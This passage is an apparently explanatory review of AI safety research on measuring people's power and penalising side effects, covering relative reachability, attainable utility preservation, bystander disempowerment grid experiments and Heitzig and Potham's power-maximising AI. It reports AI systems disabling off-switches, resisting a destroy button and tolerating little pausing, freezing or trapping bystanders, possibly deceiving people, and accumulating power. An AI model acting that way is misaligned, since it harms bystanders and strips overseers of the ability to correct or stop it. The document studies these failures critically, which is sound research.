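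This formula combines power across people first, then across time, so it gives the same result whether people take turns or one person always has control. Suppose A and B share a lamp, and each day one of them has 1 bit and the other has 0. Because of anonymity, P doesn't depend on who has the bit, so it is −0.58 every day whether they alternate or A always controls the lamp. L is therefore the same in both cases.

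In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, which calculates each person's lifetime power first and then combines the results across people. This order can favour taking turns. Over two days, with η = ρ = 1, ξ = 2 and no discounting, alternating control scores −2.17 and permanent control by A scores −2.32, although the two tie at ξ = 1. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine power across people first, mostly for pragmatic reasons. Doing so gives a figure for humanity's present power, lets an AI system receive a reward at each step, and is more common in the economics of long-term growth and climate.

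### Groups and members

Individualism leaves out some of what people can do only together. A and B may be able to lift a heavy bench together but not alone. A wall between them would take away that option, which their individual powers may hardly reflect. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could define a *collective power* for every group, based on its capability for collective goals, and build P from these. For the group containing everyone, this would be a goal-based version of joint capacity. But the number of groups grows very fast, from 7 for three people, counting each person alone, to more than a billion for thirty. Someone would also have to decide what goals each group could have.

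The theory that connects individual power to information is also incomplete for groups. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove their chain of inequalities for one human with one goal at a time. They call this the base case for a setting where several people have different private goals and an observer must infer them all from the same course of events, but they prove nothing for that setting.

P also depends on who counts as a member of the population. Leaving someone out has the same effect as assuming they are all-powerful, since either way they add nothing to the sum. If only A counts, the capture raises P from 2 to 5.

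Every new member lowers P unless their power is unlimited. If a third person joins with 2 bits of power and takes none from anyone else, P falls from 1 to 0.42. If B leaves instead, P rises from 1 to 2. Comparing P across populations of different sizes would therefore be dangerous, because a person's disappearance could count as progress. Keeping people in the population after they die avoids this, but each of them then counts as someone with no power for as long as the calculation runs.

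If we replaced the sum inside the logarithm with an average, the third joiner would leave the score at 2 bits, but removing someone with less power than the others would still raise it. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* similarly distinguishes penalties for inequality that grow with the population from those that don't. Heitzig and Potham accept that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause problems when their measure covers very large populations.

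Even with a fixed membership, P is no more reliable than the individual numbers it combines. With the list that counts 29 finishes of a box as separate goals, B has 5 bits before the partial capture and 4.91 after it. Since A rises from 2 bits to 5, P rises from 1.83 to 3.95, and the partial capture counts as a large improvement. With the original four goals, P fell from 1 to 0.91. Splitting the box into 29 goals makes B look powerful, so P, which gives most weight to the weak, gives B very little weight.

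## Measuring the loss to others against a baseline

To detect A's theft of the machine and generator, we have to compare what B has now with what B would have had in some other course of events, called the *baseline*. Researchers first used baselines to study *side effects*, the damage an AI system does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to.

### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

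r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room will walk around a vase, because the detour reduces its total reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase would. A robot asked for an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for making the omelette is larger than the penalty.

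The simplest choice for d is how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back, so breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with each step needed, unless we leave out the discount. Suppose a room has two vases, each of which can be intact or broken, which makes four states. An agent that starts with both intact can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach two, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75.

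R describes only what the acting agent can reach, so a penalty based on it can miss losses to others. Suppose A locks B's tools in a cupboard and keeps the key. A can put them back at any time, so A can still reach every state it could reach before, and the undiscounted penalty is zero even though B has lost the use of the tools. If A smashed the tools, there would be a penalty, because A couldn't restore them.

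*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is a similar penalty from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. (Alexander Turner also devised POWER.) The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

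Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

divided by a scaling term and multiplied by a weight λ. In small grid worlds, an agent with 30 random auxiliary rewards avoided pushing a crate into a corner and avoided bumping into a pacing human. It avoided both for the same reason, which is that the collision would have changed what the agent itself could achieve.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses. If the auxiliary rewards are uniform and concern only A's bench, A's machine changes A's prospects by 0.17 on average (from 0.80 to 0.97), whether it runs off the generator or takes all of B's current. So AUP discourages the harmless expansion as much as the capture of B's current. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it discourages neither.

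Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that would otherwise be switched off can achieve more by staying on, and in their tests an agent penalised only for losses did disable the switch. Its designers then lose the ability to stop it. Penalising every gain discourages this without measuring anything about the designers, but it also penalises gains that harm nobody.

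Someone also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the system runs, to get a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The paper also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, which could in principle measure other people's options.

### Sushi, vases and a winding road

Both penalties need a baseline, and a poor one gives the agent odd incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested three.

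| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry human can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

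If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change, including those other people make, such as eating a meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault *interference*. They call a second fault *offsetting*, which can occur when the baseline is inaction. If the agent rescues a vase that would otherwise have broken, it is penalized for the intact vase until it puts the vase back. Not every penalty had both faults, but the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues had introduced, avoided them in all the tests.

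The stepwise baseline has two weaknesses. First, it can underestimate harm that takes time to appear. In the off-switch world, a comparison one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, although the full effect is worth 250 at the discount rate used. The remedy is to simulate what would follow each choice if the agent then did nothing. Second, doing nothing can be disastrous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, the car will crash whenever the agent stops steering. The agent can therefore spill coffee in the car without penalty, because a crash would have spilled it too.

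Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising a fall in empowerment, but this penalty can miss a loss when an agent swaps one option for another. If the agent replaces the sushi with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same although the sushi is gone.

### Counting other agents' prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that these penalties look only at the acting agent's own future abilities. In their method, the agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. On reaching a final state s′, the agent receives its own reward, multiplied by α₁, plus

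γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′).

Each V gives the reward that some other agent can expect from s′, and P(V) is the probability of that V. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others.

This formula rewards helping as well as avoiding harm. A second version counts only losses, by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. A third uses only the lowest V among the other agents. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for whoever comes next. Under the first version, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the second, it returns the doll to where it found it, because any other place would be further from one of them. Under the third, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any of them might have to make to reach it is as short as possible.

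In another experiment, two agents acted at the same time, and each had to make a box in a factory that opened only with a key. There was only one key. The first agent's reward included α₂ times the second agent's reward.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
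| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it cares even a little about the second. If it lets the second go first, it loses 8 and spares the second a loss of 8, so it will do this only if it cares more about the second agent than about itself.

Caring about one agent can also burden another. In a third example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit. When the acting agent cares about the gardener ten times as much as about itself, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path.

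Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for different agents may be on different scales, and that an agent may leave its task unfinished to avoid the final penalty. The loss-only version also uses the starting state as its baseline, so it can encourage interference. Because V measures expected reward, options an agent would never use have no value.

### Bystander disempowerment

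In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues count a bystander's options without asking what the bystander wants. An assistant (A) helps a user (U) in a world that also contains a bystander (B). Let E_B(s; π_A) be B's effective empowerment in state s when the assistant follows policy π_A. Over a whole episode, B gets

J_B(π_A) = E[Σ_t γᵗ · E_B(s_t; π_A)].

*Bystander disempowerment* is the difference between this total under a reference policy and under the assistant's actual policy:

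D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A).

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so the difference is due to the assistant.

Yang and colleagues argue that this measure detects losses that reachability misses. If A locks B out and puts a stool on B's bench every evening, the bench can still have a stool on it, but B no longer controls whether it does. Because the measure compares totals, however, useless lights can hide a capture, as they did with empowerment.

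Their theorem describes when an assistant will disempower a bystander. Call an action a *local trade-off* if, counting everything that follows, it gives the user at least δ_U more empowerment than the reference policy would, and gives the bystander at least δ_B less. Let η be the amount by which the learned assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference would, added up over the states it visits. If the bystander's gains from everything else are at most ε, then

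η · δ_B > ε implies D_B > 0.

The proof splits D_B into the losses from the extra trade-off actions, said to total at least η · δ_B, and the gains from everything else, which total at most ε. If the losses are larger, the bystander loses overall. A bottleneck is a special case, because an assistant that can close a passage makes a local trade-off if closing it helps the user and leaves the bystander with fewer reachable states.

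The proof seems to count some losses more than once, because δ_B already includes everything that follows an action. Suppose an assistant walks ten steps down a corridor, where any wrong step would end the attempt, and then shuts a door. The bystander loses 1 bit only once, when the door shuts. If a random assistant takes the right step one time in five, η is 8 and δ_B is 0.8 (ignoring discounting), so the proof puts the loss at 6.4 bits or more. If the same assistant had earlier given the bystander 3 bits, the theorem would predict a loss even though the bystander gained 2 bits overall. We can make ε large enough to cover the double counting, but we would already have to know most of the answer to choose it. The theorem is more useful for describing the mechanism than for predicting harm.

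### Four hundred small grids

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. They generated 400 layouts of five by five cells, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them reached a goal. Each episode lasted 50 steps.

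They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's current goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts where the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
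|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the first two kinds of assistant, with no statistically significant differences. For the two more capable kinds, the differences were large and significant even though the layouts in each row were the same, so the harm depends on the assistant's objective as well as on the layout. More capability didn't always mean more harm, since the rate for empowerment-maximising assistants fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and is less likely to get in the bystander's way while doing so.

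They also looked closely at one badly affected layout for each kind of assistant, and found four mechanisms:

- *Blocking.* The assistant that could only push shoved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- *Bottlenecks.* The assistant that could also pull lined up boxes to leave a narrow gap, and stood in it.
- *Leaving someone trapped.* The bystander started behind a box in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.
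- *Freezing.* The assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

Freezing is the clearest example of the motive suggested by the two-switch lamp, where A gained control by taping down B's switch. Nobody told the goal-inferring assistant to lower the bystander's score. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

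They explain the 27% by saying that the empowerment-maximising assistant already assumes the bystander moves at random, and so has less reason to freeze it. This is puzzling, because in the lamp example a neighbour who moved at random was worth restraining. The real reason may be how they estimate empowerment. They simulate three steps, trying each of an agent's possible first moves and then moving everyone at random, and measure how much the first move reveals about where the agent ends up. If the simulated bystander keeps moving even when it should be frozen, freezing it can't raise the user's estimated empowerment.

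This method also measures something narrower than the loss of influence in the definition. The assistant's policy affects the estimate only through the states it creates, such as a box beside the bystander. If an assistant stood back and cancelled every move the bystander made, the estimate would show no harm until the surroundings changed. The experiments therefore test only whether assistants leave bystanders in cramped positions.

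The percentages count any loss to the bystander, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score 50%. By that standard, 96% is very high, but 27% and 31% mean that the bystander usually did at least as well as under the reference policy. The layouts also aren't typical, because the generator starts the user in a cramped cell with boxes next to it and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path.

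### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues' first attempt at a remedy was to train an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts where an agent had to pick up a key before entering its goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. In the one layout they show in detail, both still did better than with an assistant acting at random.

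This result differs from the case of A's machine, where the sum rose even though the machine took all of B's current. A gained 3 bits from that machine, and nothing in these grids offers a comparable gain. The estimate measures only what an agent's first move reveals, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of moves. An assistant that could give its user many more moves might still sacrifice the bystander.

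Yang and colleagues give the two people equal weight but point out that nobody knows the right weights. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that leaves its user somewhat worse off to preserve other people's options might be better aligned with society's values, but they leave open whether users should have to accept this.

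### A random assistant as the standard

All these figures depend on the reference policy. In the experiments, this policy is an assistant that picks its actions at random, though Yang and colleagues describe it as "no assistance". The random assistant moves boxes and occasionally frees someone by accident.

Suppose the bystander trapped in the corner has 0 bits of empowerment while trapped and 1 bit once free, and a random assistant has a 1 in 20 chance of removing the box at each step and never puts it back. Over 50 steps, the bystander would be free for about 32 on average. Measured against this random baseline, an assistant that never touched the box would have a D_B of about 32 bits, ignoring discounting. If the baseline were instead an assistant that did nothing, its D_B would be zero.

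A random reference can also hide harm, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. If one action in ten is a freeze and each freeze lasts three steps, the random assistant keeps the bystander frozen 27% of the time. A trained assistant that froze the bystander 20% of the time would look like an improvement. This may also help explain the low rate for empowerment-maximising assistants in the last row of the table, since an assistant that rarely froze anyone would compare well with the random one. The 96% is more striking because those assistants did worse than one that froze people at random.

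Inaction is a more natural baseline, but it can encourage offsetting. Suppose the assistant moves the box out of the corner to clear a path for the user, which also frees the bystander. Under the inaction baseline, the assistant can then put the box back without penalty, because the bystander would have been trapped anyway. The stepwise baseline counts putting it back as a loss.

Any comparison of averages also lets gains to some people cancel losses to others. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills the rest. Both leave 80% alive, but the second kills some people who would have recovered without it, and they are 10% of all its patients. To detect this, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with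 what would have happened to the same person under a *default action*, and average only the losses:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))].

Here U is how well off the person is. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment has a harm of 0 and the second a harm of 0.1. D_B is the difference between two averages, so it would be the same for both treatments. An assistant that trapped some bystanders and freed just as many others would also have a D_B near zero.

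### Four baselines in the workshop

Suppose a neighbour, C, sometimes tries to take the workshop's current. A fair share of the current lets each joiner run a few tools, which gives each of them 2 bits of empowerment. The table shows B's loss, in bits, in four cases.

| What happens | Compared with the day before | Compared with A doing nothing | Compared with a fair share | Compared with A doing nothing and C staying away |
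|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's machine takes all the current | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A storm cuts the current and A does nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes all the current just before C would have | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B's machine has been taking all the current, and A takes half of it back | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first row is the original capture, and all four baselines give the same result for it. In the second row, using the day before as the baseline counts a loss caused by the weather as A's doing. An assistant with that baseline would have a reason to prevent every loss around it, whatever the cause, much like the agent that took the sushi off the belt.

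In the last row, B falls from 5 bits to 2 and A rises from 0 to 2. This is a loss under every baseline except the fair share, because the others start from whatever distribution existed before A acted. An assistant that avoids causing losses relative to inaction will therefore protect someone who has already captured a resource. But the fair-share baseline requires someone to decide what share is fair, and a share of current is easier to define than a share of options.

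### The rival who would have taken it anyway

The third row is a version of an old problem about causes. Richens and colleagues describe Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so a comparison with inaction shows no harm, yet Alice has plainly robbed him. If inaction were the only baseline, each thief could claim that the other would have stolen the clubs anyway. An AI system that takes resources could use the same excuse when competing systems would have taken them.

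Richens and colleagues solve this by ignoring the effect of Alice's action on Eve. They hold Eve's action fixed at what she actually did, which was not to steal, and ask what Bob would have had if Alice hadn't stolen either. The last column of the table holds C fixed in the same way.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reach the same verdict in another way. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than a *default utility*, a level set in advance, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. Here we can hold fixed that Eve took nothing, which makes Alice's theft the cause.

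But ignoring the rival can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone who has no other way to help Bob shoots him to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and, according to the paper, that the shooter didn't. Yet the two cases have the same causal structure and differ only in their labels. Richens and colleagues conclude that asking about an action's direct effect is different from asking about its total effect, and that someone has to choose which question to ask.

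The same choice arises if A takes most of B's current, leaving B with 1 bit, and this stops C from taking all of it. The direct loss is 1 bit, but B has 1 bit more than if A had done nothing. These amounts are the same whatever A's reason for acting. The total effect seems more relevant if A did it to protect B, but if A did it to run the machine, B can reasonably complain about the direct loss.

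### Losses that seem legitimate

A person can lose options without having a good reason to complain. Suppose an attacker comes into the workshop with a hammer to smash B's tools, and A takes the hammer away. The attacker could have attacked or not, and now has only one option, a loss of 1 bit. Compared with A doing nothing, B gains 2 bits because the tools survive. A penalty that counts only losses relative to inaction is therefore 1 bit if A disarms the attacker and zero if A stands by. Adding up gains and losses correctly favors disarming the attacker here, with a net gain of 1 bit, but it would wrongly favor standing by if the attacker had 16 different ways to use the hammer.

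Taking the last seat on a bus is a more ordinary example. While the seat is empty, A and B can each sit or stand, so each has 1 bit of empowerment if the other stays put. If A sits down, B has 0 bits. A can avoid causing B this loss only by standing, so if both follow a rule against causing others any loss, the seat stays empty for the whole journey.

Beckers and colleagues would say that this depends on the default. They consider a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. They think it reasonable to say that the customer harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the waiter merely failed to gain. The causes and payoffs are the same in both cases, and only what the waiter could expect differs. Similarly, B has a complaint if B reserved the seat, but not if anyone was free to take it. The attacker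 had no claim to an option to smash tools, so the attacker's default can leave that option out.

Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and offer no general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues likewise leave the choice of default action to whoever uses their measure. This makes both definitions less useful for an AI system that has to act on its own, because it would need to know what people are entitled to before it could measure their losses.

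A contract is a harder case still. Suppose A and B bid for a job that pays enough to buy a machine and a generator, and A wins with a better offer. If A hadn't bid, B would have won and gone from 2 bits to 5, so B loses 3 bits because of A's bid. If a third bidder would have beaten B anyway, B loses nothing because of A's bid, although A did the same thing. If A had instead won by bribing the customer, B would have lost the same 3 bits as in the first case, but most people think B has a complaint about the bribe and none about the better offer.

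We could use an honest bid as A's default action, much as Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent doctor with standard clinical practice. B then loses nothing when A bids honestly, and loses 3 bits when A bribes if B would otherwise have won. But Beckers and colleagues point out that anyone who follows the default action does no harm by definition. A doctor may prescribe the recommended drug and set off a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If the recommended treatment is the default, the measured harm is zero, though the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. In the contract example, the measured harm of a bribe can also be zero. If A's honest bid would have won anyway, B loses nothing from the bribe, and A has no reason under this measure to stay honest.

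## Using the measures to design and test AI systems

A penalty for other people's losses restrains an AI system that already has a goal. Some researchers would instead make people's options the goal, so that a designer wouldn't have to work out what each person wants. Others use the same measures to test systems built for another purpose.

### Empowerment in place of the three laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. A robot can follow these laws only if it understands words such as "harm". In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a substitute that, according to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, needs no language. The robot keeps the human's empowerment high, which discourages injuries without defining them, because an injured person can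 do less. It also maintains its own empowerment, since a broken robot can do nothing, and stays responsive to the human by preserving the human's transfer empowerment over it.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton had used a similar mixture for computer-game companions in 2016, called *coupled empowerment maximisation*. It combines the companion's empowerment, the player's, and a transfer empowerment between the two. Reversing the sign on the player's empowerment produced the opponents that shoved the player into the lava.

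A weighted sum of empowerments lacks the strict order of Asimov's laws, so no fixed weight on a human's empowerment protects it against every possible gain to a robot. Suppose joiner A is a robot, B is a human, and the robot maximizes a weighted sum of its own empowerment and B's, without the transfer term. If the robot takes all the current, it gains 3 bits and B loses 2, so with equal weights the robot takes it. B is safe only if B's weight is more than 1.5 times the robot's. If the robot gained 8 bits instead of 3, B's weight would have to be more than 4 times the robot's.

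### Assistants that raise one person's options

Much of the later work leaves out the robot's empowerment and trains an assistant to increase one person's empowerment. The main difficulty is then estimating that empowerment, because exact channel capacities take too long to compute outside small worlds.

Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) added human empowerment to the assistant's reward. They replaced the capacity with a proxy, which Heitzig and Potham describe as the variance of the states a person would end up in by acting at random. Du and colleagues found that this method helped where guessing the person's goal failed, and also tried it with human participants in a simulated control task. But variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. In a corridor with positions 0 to 10, a person who can end up only at one end or the other has a variance of 25, while a person who can end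 up at any of the 11 positions has a variance of 10. Noise that nobody controls, as with the flickering lamp, can also increase the variance.

Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) had their assistant increase the number of states another agent could reach. In three simulated environments, the assistant did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate. Yang and colleagues note that this count is simpler to compute because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. The count may therefore not distinguish between B being able to make a stool and someone else putting one on B's bench.

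Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) returned to mutual information and estimated effective empowerment by *contrastive learning*. A neural network is given the present situation and several possible futures. One of these futures really followed and the rest come from other runs, and the network learns to pick out the real one. If knowing the person's action makes this easier, the action influences the future. Their assistant did better than earlier methods in simple test worlds and also worked in the cooking game Overcooked. They also proved that if rewards are spread uniformly over states, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward an agent can expect.

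None of these assistants had a bystander to consider. Yang and colleagues describe the earlier work as covering either an assistant with one simulated user, or users and bystanders who are adversaries. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* studies teams, and adds agents' potential influence on each other's actions to their reward. With this addition, the agents learned three cooperative tasks faster and succeeded more often, but the study considered only members of the team.

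### Suggesting only the obvious

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such suggestions often start well but continue past a point where the programmer needs to make a decision, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to stop at those points.

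Their argument is that the user's next piece of text can't carry more information about the rest of the program than the entropy of that piece. Text that anyone could predict therefore gives the user little effective empowerment, and the assistant may as well write it. To build training examples, they cut programs at random places and asked a language model how likely each continuation was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation x for which

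−log₂ p(x | text so far) < η.

The threshold η sets how predictable the suggestion must be. The whole suggestion must have a probability of at least 0.80 when η = 0.32, but only 0.0625 when η = 4. If every token (a word or piece of a word) is 95% predictable, the suggestion can be up to 4 tokens long at the first threshold and up to 54 at the second.

This bound works in only one direction, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The method also doesn't estimate how many different programs the user could still write, so it only approximates empowerment, by assuming that people's important choices are hard to predict.

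In simulations, the language model Gemma-3-27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. It solved 192% more problems on average with assistants trained by this method than with assistants trained to suggest stretches of text regardless of how predictable they were. Gemma had also written the solutions in the training set, so the assistants had learned to predict the same model they later helped. But when another model played the programmer, it also solved more problems with assistants trained by this method.

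Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to use two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One was trained with η = 4, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
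| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Multiplying these figures gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. So people preferred the assistant that wrote less. This fits the idea of leaving decisions to the user, but people may just like fewer and shorter suggestions, regardless of where the suggestions stop. The simulations are better evidence on this point because they included assistants with a limit of 10 tokens, and the trained assistants still led to more solved problems.

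### An AI that softly maximises everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to consider everyone in its model of the world. It would steer towards higher long-term aggregate power, the measure that gives most weight to people who have least. It would choose action a with a probability proportional to

2^(β_r · Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, expected after action a. This is *soft maximisation*, because the system usually prefers better actions but doesn't always take the best one. If one action is better than another by 1 bit, the system is twice as likely to choose it when β_r = 1, and 32 times as likely when β_r = 5. Their 2026 paper has no experiments with such a system. It predicts the system's behaviour partly by proofs about very small worlds and partly by conjecture.

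The first proof concerns *confirmation*. Suppose a person wants a robot to cut a board either long or short, and gives the wrong command one time in ten. The robot can commit itself to cutting only after k matching commands in a row, and to starting again after a mismatch. With ε for the error rate and γ for the person's discount rate, the person's capability for getting the right cut is

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)).

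With γ = 0.99, this is 0.891 for one command, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The robot therefore asks for confirmation once, which reduces the chance of a wrong cut from 10% to about 1.2%. If the person were wrong 40% of the time, it would ask twice. At 49%, it would obey immediately, because the commands would be little better than chance and asking again would mostly waste time. The proof assumes one human and a robot that considers only that person's present power. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for the person's mistakes.

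The second proof concerns *binding commitments*. Suppose a perfectly rational person is unsure what a robot will do, and the robot can promise in advance how it will behave. If the robot commits to what it would have done anyway, the person can plan around it, so the person's capability for each goal stays the same or rises. Heitzig and Potham also imagine a robot with a few buttons, each committing it to a different policy. The robot would group people's possible goals and label each button with a policy that serves one group.

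Heitzig and Potham (2025) built this incentive in more directly. They had the robot calculate people's power as if people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so every promise the robot made raised their calculated power. They say they chose this assumption to create the incentive, not because it was realistic.

In the third proof, the robot decides whether to leave its pause button and destroy button working. Each working button gives the person one more bit of power while the robot exists, because the person can choose whether to use it. But the person loses d bits of assistance while the robot is paused, and loses them permanently if it is destroyed. Heitzig and Potham find that, for large amounts of power, the robot leaves the pause button working when roughly γ_r · p · d < 1, where p is the chance that the person has the robot paused at any given step and γ_r is the robot's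 discount rate. For most settings, it disables the destroy button.

The printed proof, however, raises the person's bits to a power, whereas the objective uses them as an exponent. Corrected for this, with both inequality parameters ξ and η equal to 1, the condition becomes

γ_r · p · (2ᵈ − 1) < 1.

The robot then tolerates much less pausing if its help is valuable. The table gives the highest p at which the robot leaves the pause button on when γ_r = 0.99.

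| Value of the robot's help | Printed condition | Corrected condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any | Any |
| 3 bits | 34% | 14% |
| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

So the claim that the robot will probably accept being paused holds if the robot is modestly useful, but is doubtful if it is very useful. The robot still resists destruction after the correction. Even if its help is worth only 1 bit and nobody ever pauses it, the robot disables the destroy button once the chance of destruction exceeds about 1 in 600 per step.

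The model also treats people's use of the buttons as random. In practice, people are most likely to want to turn a robot off when it is doing something wrong, but the robot in this model never does anything wrong. An operator who wanted a dependable off-switch would have to impose it separately or make the robot uncertain whether it is acting correctly.

Heitzig and Potham make several other predictions without proof. The system would tend to follow social norms, because people's plans rely on others following them. It would give people dangerous tools only if it expected them not to hurt themselves, and would be even more careful about tools for hurting others. It might also deceive people about each other. If everyone cheats because they expect the others to cheat, a false belief that the others are honest could increase everyone's capability. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this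 deception by penalizing any gap between people's beliefs about each other and the system's own predictions.

### The AI's own power

Aggregate power has a term for each human but none for the AI system. If A is the AI in the workshop and B is the only human, a machine that runs off the generator raises A's power from 2 bits to 5 without changing the objective. A machine that raised A's power to 50 bits wouldn't change it either, as long as B's power stayed the same in the model.

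Any growth in A's power that helps B, even slightly, raises the score under this objective. Suppose one plan raises B's power by 1 bit and leaves A as it is. Another raises B's power by 1.1 bits and multiplies A's options by a thousand. A strict maximiser would choose the second plan. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that does research and tells a person all its findings, some of which only the AI can understand and use. They call this *inadvertent power-seeking* and say that whether this is a problem is debatable if human power rises as well.

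One concern is that B's measured power depends on how A is expected to behave. If A holds the only key to the workshop and the model predicts that A will open the door whenever B asks, B's measured power is the same as if B also had a key, apart from any delay. If that prediction failed because A broke down or somebody changed A's objective, B could do much less than the measure indicated, and A would still have everything it had accumulated.

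Heitzig and Potham suggest two precautions in an appendix. The AI system could plan as though it might stop working at any step, which would give A a reason to hand B a key. It could also plan as though it might become corrupted and start reducing human power, which would give A a reason to avoid holding power that a corrupted version could misuse. The appendix doesn't test how strong this second effect would be. A penalty on A's own gains, as in attainable utility preservation, would be more direct but would also discourage harmless ones.

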